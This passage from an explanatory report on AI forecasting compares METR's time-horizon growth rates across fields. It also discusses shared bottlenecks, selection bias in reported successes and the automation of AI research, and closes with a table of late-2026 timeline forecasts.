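| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer's screen or browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use improved about as fast as software but was roughly two years behind, while driving improved much more slowly. An ability that doubles every four months grows 512-fold over three years, compared with about 3.5-fold for one that doubles every 20 months. An average of the two rates would not help predict either.

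METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing, but the estimates are rough. Many benchmarks lacked human timings, and for some METR had only a total score and had to assume a value for β. The length of a video hardly affected how difficult questions about it were, so a time horizon made little sense for those questions. The benchmarks also mostly left out the main skills of managers and nurses, who hold the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States.

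By 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR doesn't test every model either, so a gap in its data doesn't mean progress has stopped. Its tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and a program to check the answer. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer could do in a day than to what an experienced employee could.

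### Continued gains or a shared bottleneck

Broad gains could make further gains more likely, because a method that has worked in ten fields may work in an eleventh. But if progress in all ten depends on the same thing, such as cheaper chips, it could stall in all of them at once.

Suppose each of ten fields has a 20% chance of stalling next year. The chance that all ten stall is about one in ten million if their causes are independent, but 20% if they share a single cause. On average two fields stall in either case, but a shared cause makes it more likely that all ten advance or all ten stall.

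The systems of 2022 and 2023 fell between these cases, because some shared a method and others did not. A chip shortage, for example, would hurt language models more than a drone that learned to race on one workstation.

Researchers in the 2023 survey thought cheaper computing had contributed most to the past decade's progress, though they also gave substantial credit to data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, or models' inability to keep learning from experience, could slow progress. METR's comparison showed no sign of a shared slowdown in 2025, but a limit not yet reached would not appear in past data.

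Progress in AI research itself could speed up progress in the other fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's self-reported figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the estimate is right, it is a stronger reason to expect faster progress than the number of advances on any list. The acceleration could still fade if Anthropic cannot get enough computing power for its experiments.

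### What the published successes leave out

Reports of AI progress mostly describe successes. Suppose laboratories try AI on 100 tasks and publish 20 headline results, all of them genuine. The success rate is 20% if the other 80 attempts failed, but 60% if 40 of them worked and attracted no attention. The published results are the same in both cases, so readers can't work out the success rate from them.

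How much a forecaster can learn from breadth depends on whether the tasks were chosen before or after the results were known. Suppose one theory is that a method works on 60% of new tasks, and another is that it works on 30%. Each success on a task chosen in advance doubles the odds in favour of the first theory, so ten successes in a row multiply them by 1,024. Ten successes that a laboratory picked afterwards could have appeared under either theory. If the forecaster learned that only 20 of the 100 attempts had worked, the evidence would favour the second theory.

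Selection also makes the fields look more alike. A reader who sees transformers' many successes but none of their failures will overestimate how much progress depends on them. That exaggerates the case for both continued gains and a shared bottleneck.

Forecasting contests partly avoid this problem because they fix the benchmarks before anyone knows the results. MATH wasn't an easy target either. At least one person had told its creators that it was pointless because models were so far from solving it. But four benchmarks are a small sample, and METR warns that researchers may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Margondai and colleagues point out that most headline claims that AI has overtaken experts come from the companies that made the systems.

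The breadth of these advances should therefore raise forecasts most for tasks like those AI has already improved at, which a computer can practise easily and score automatically. It is much weaker evidence that AI will improve at nursing or household repairs.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because they concern different events.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
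|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
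| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |

Individual forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

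That change relied partly on METR's time horizons. In August the group acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers instead, and then moved its forecasts earlier again because of METR's report on Anthropic.
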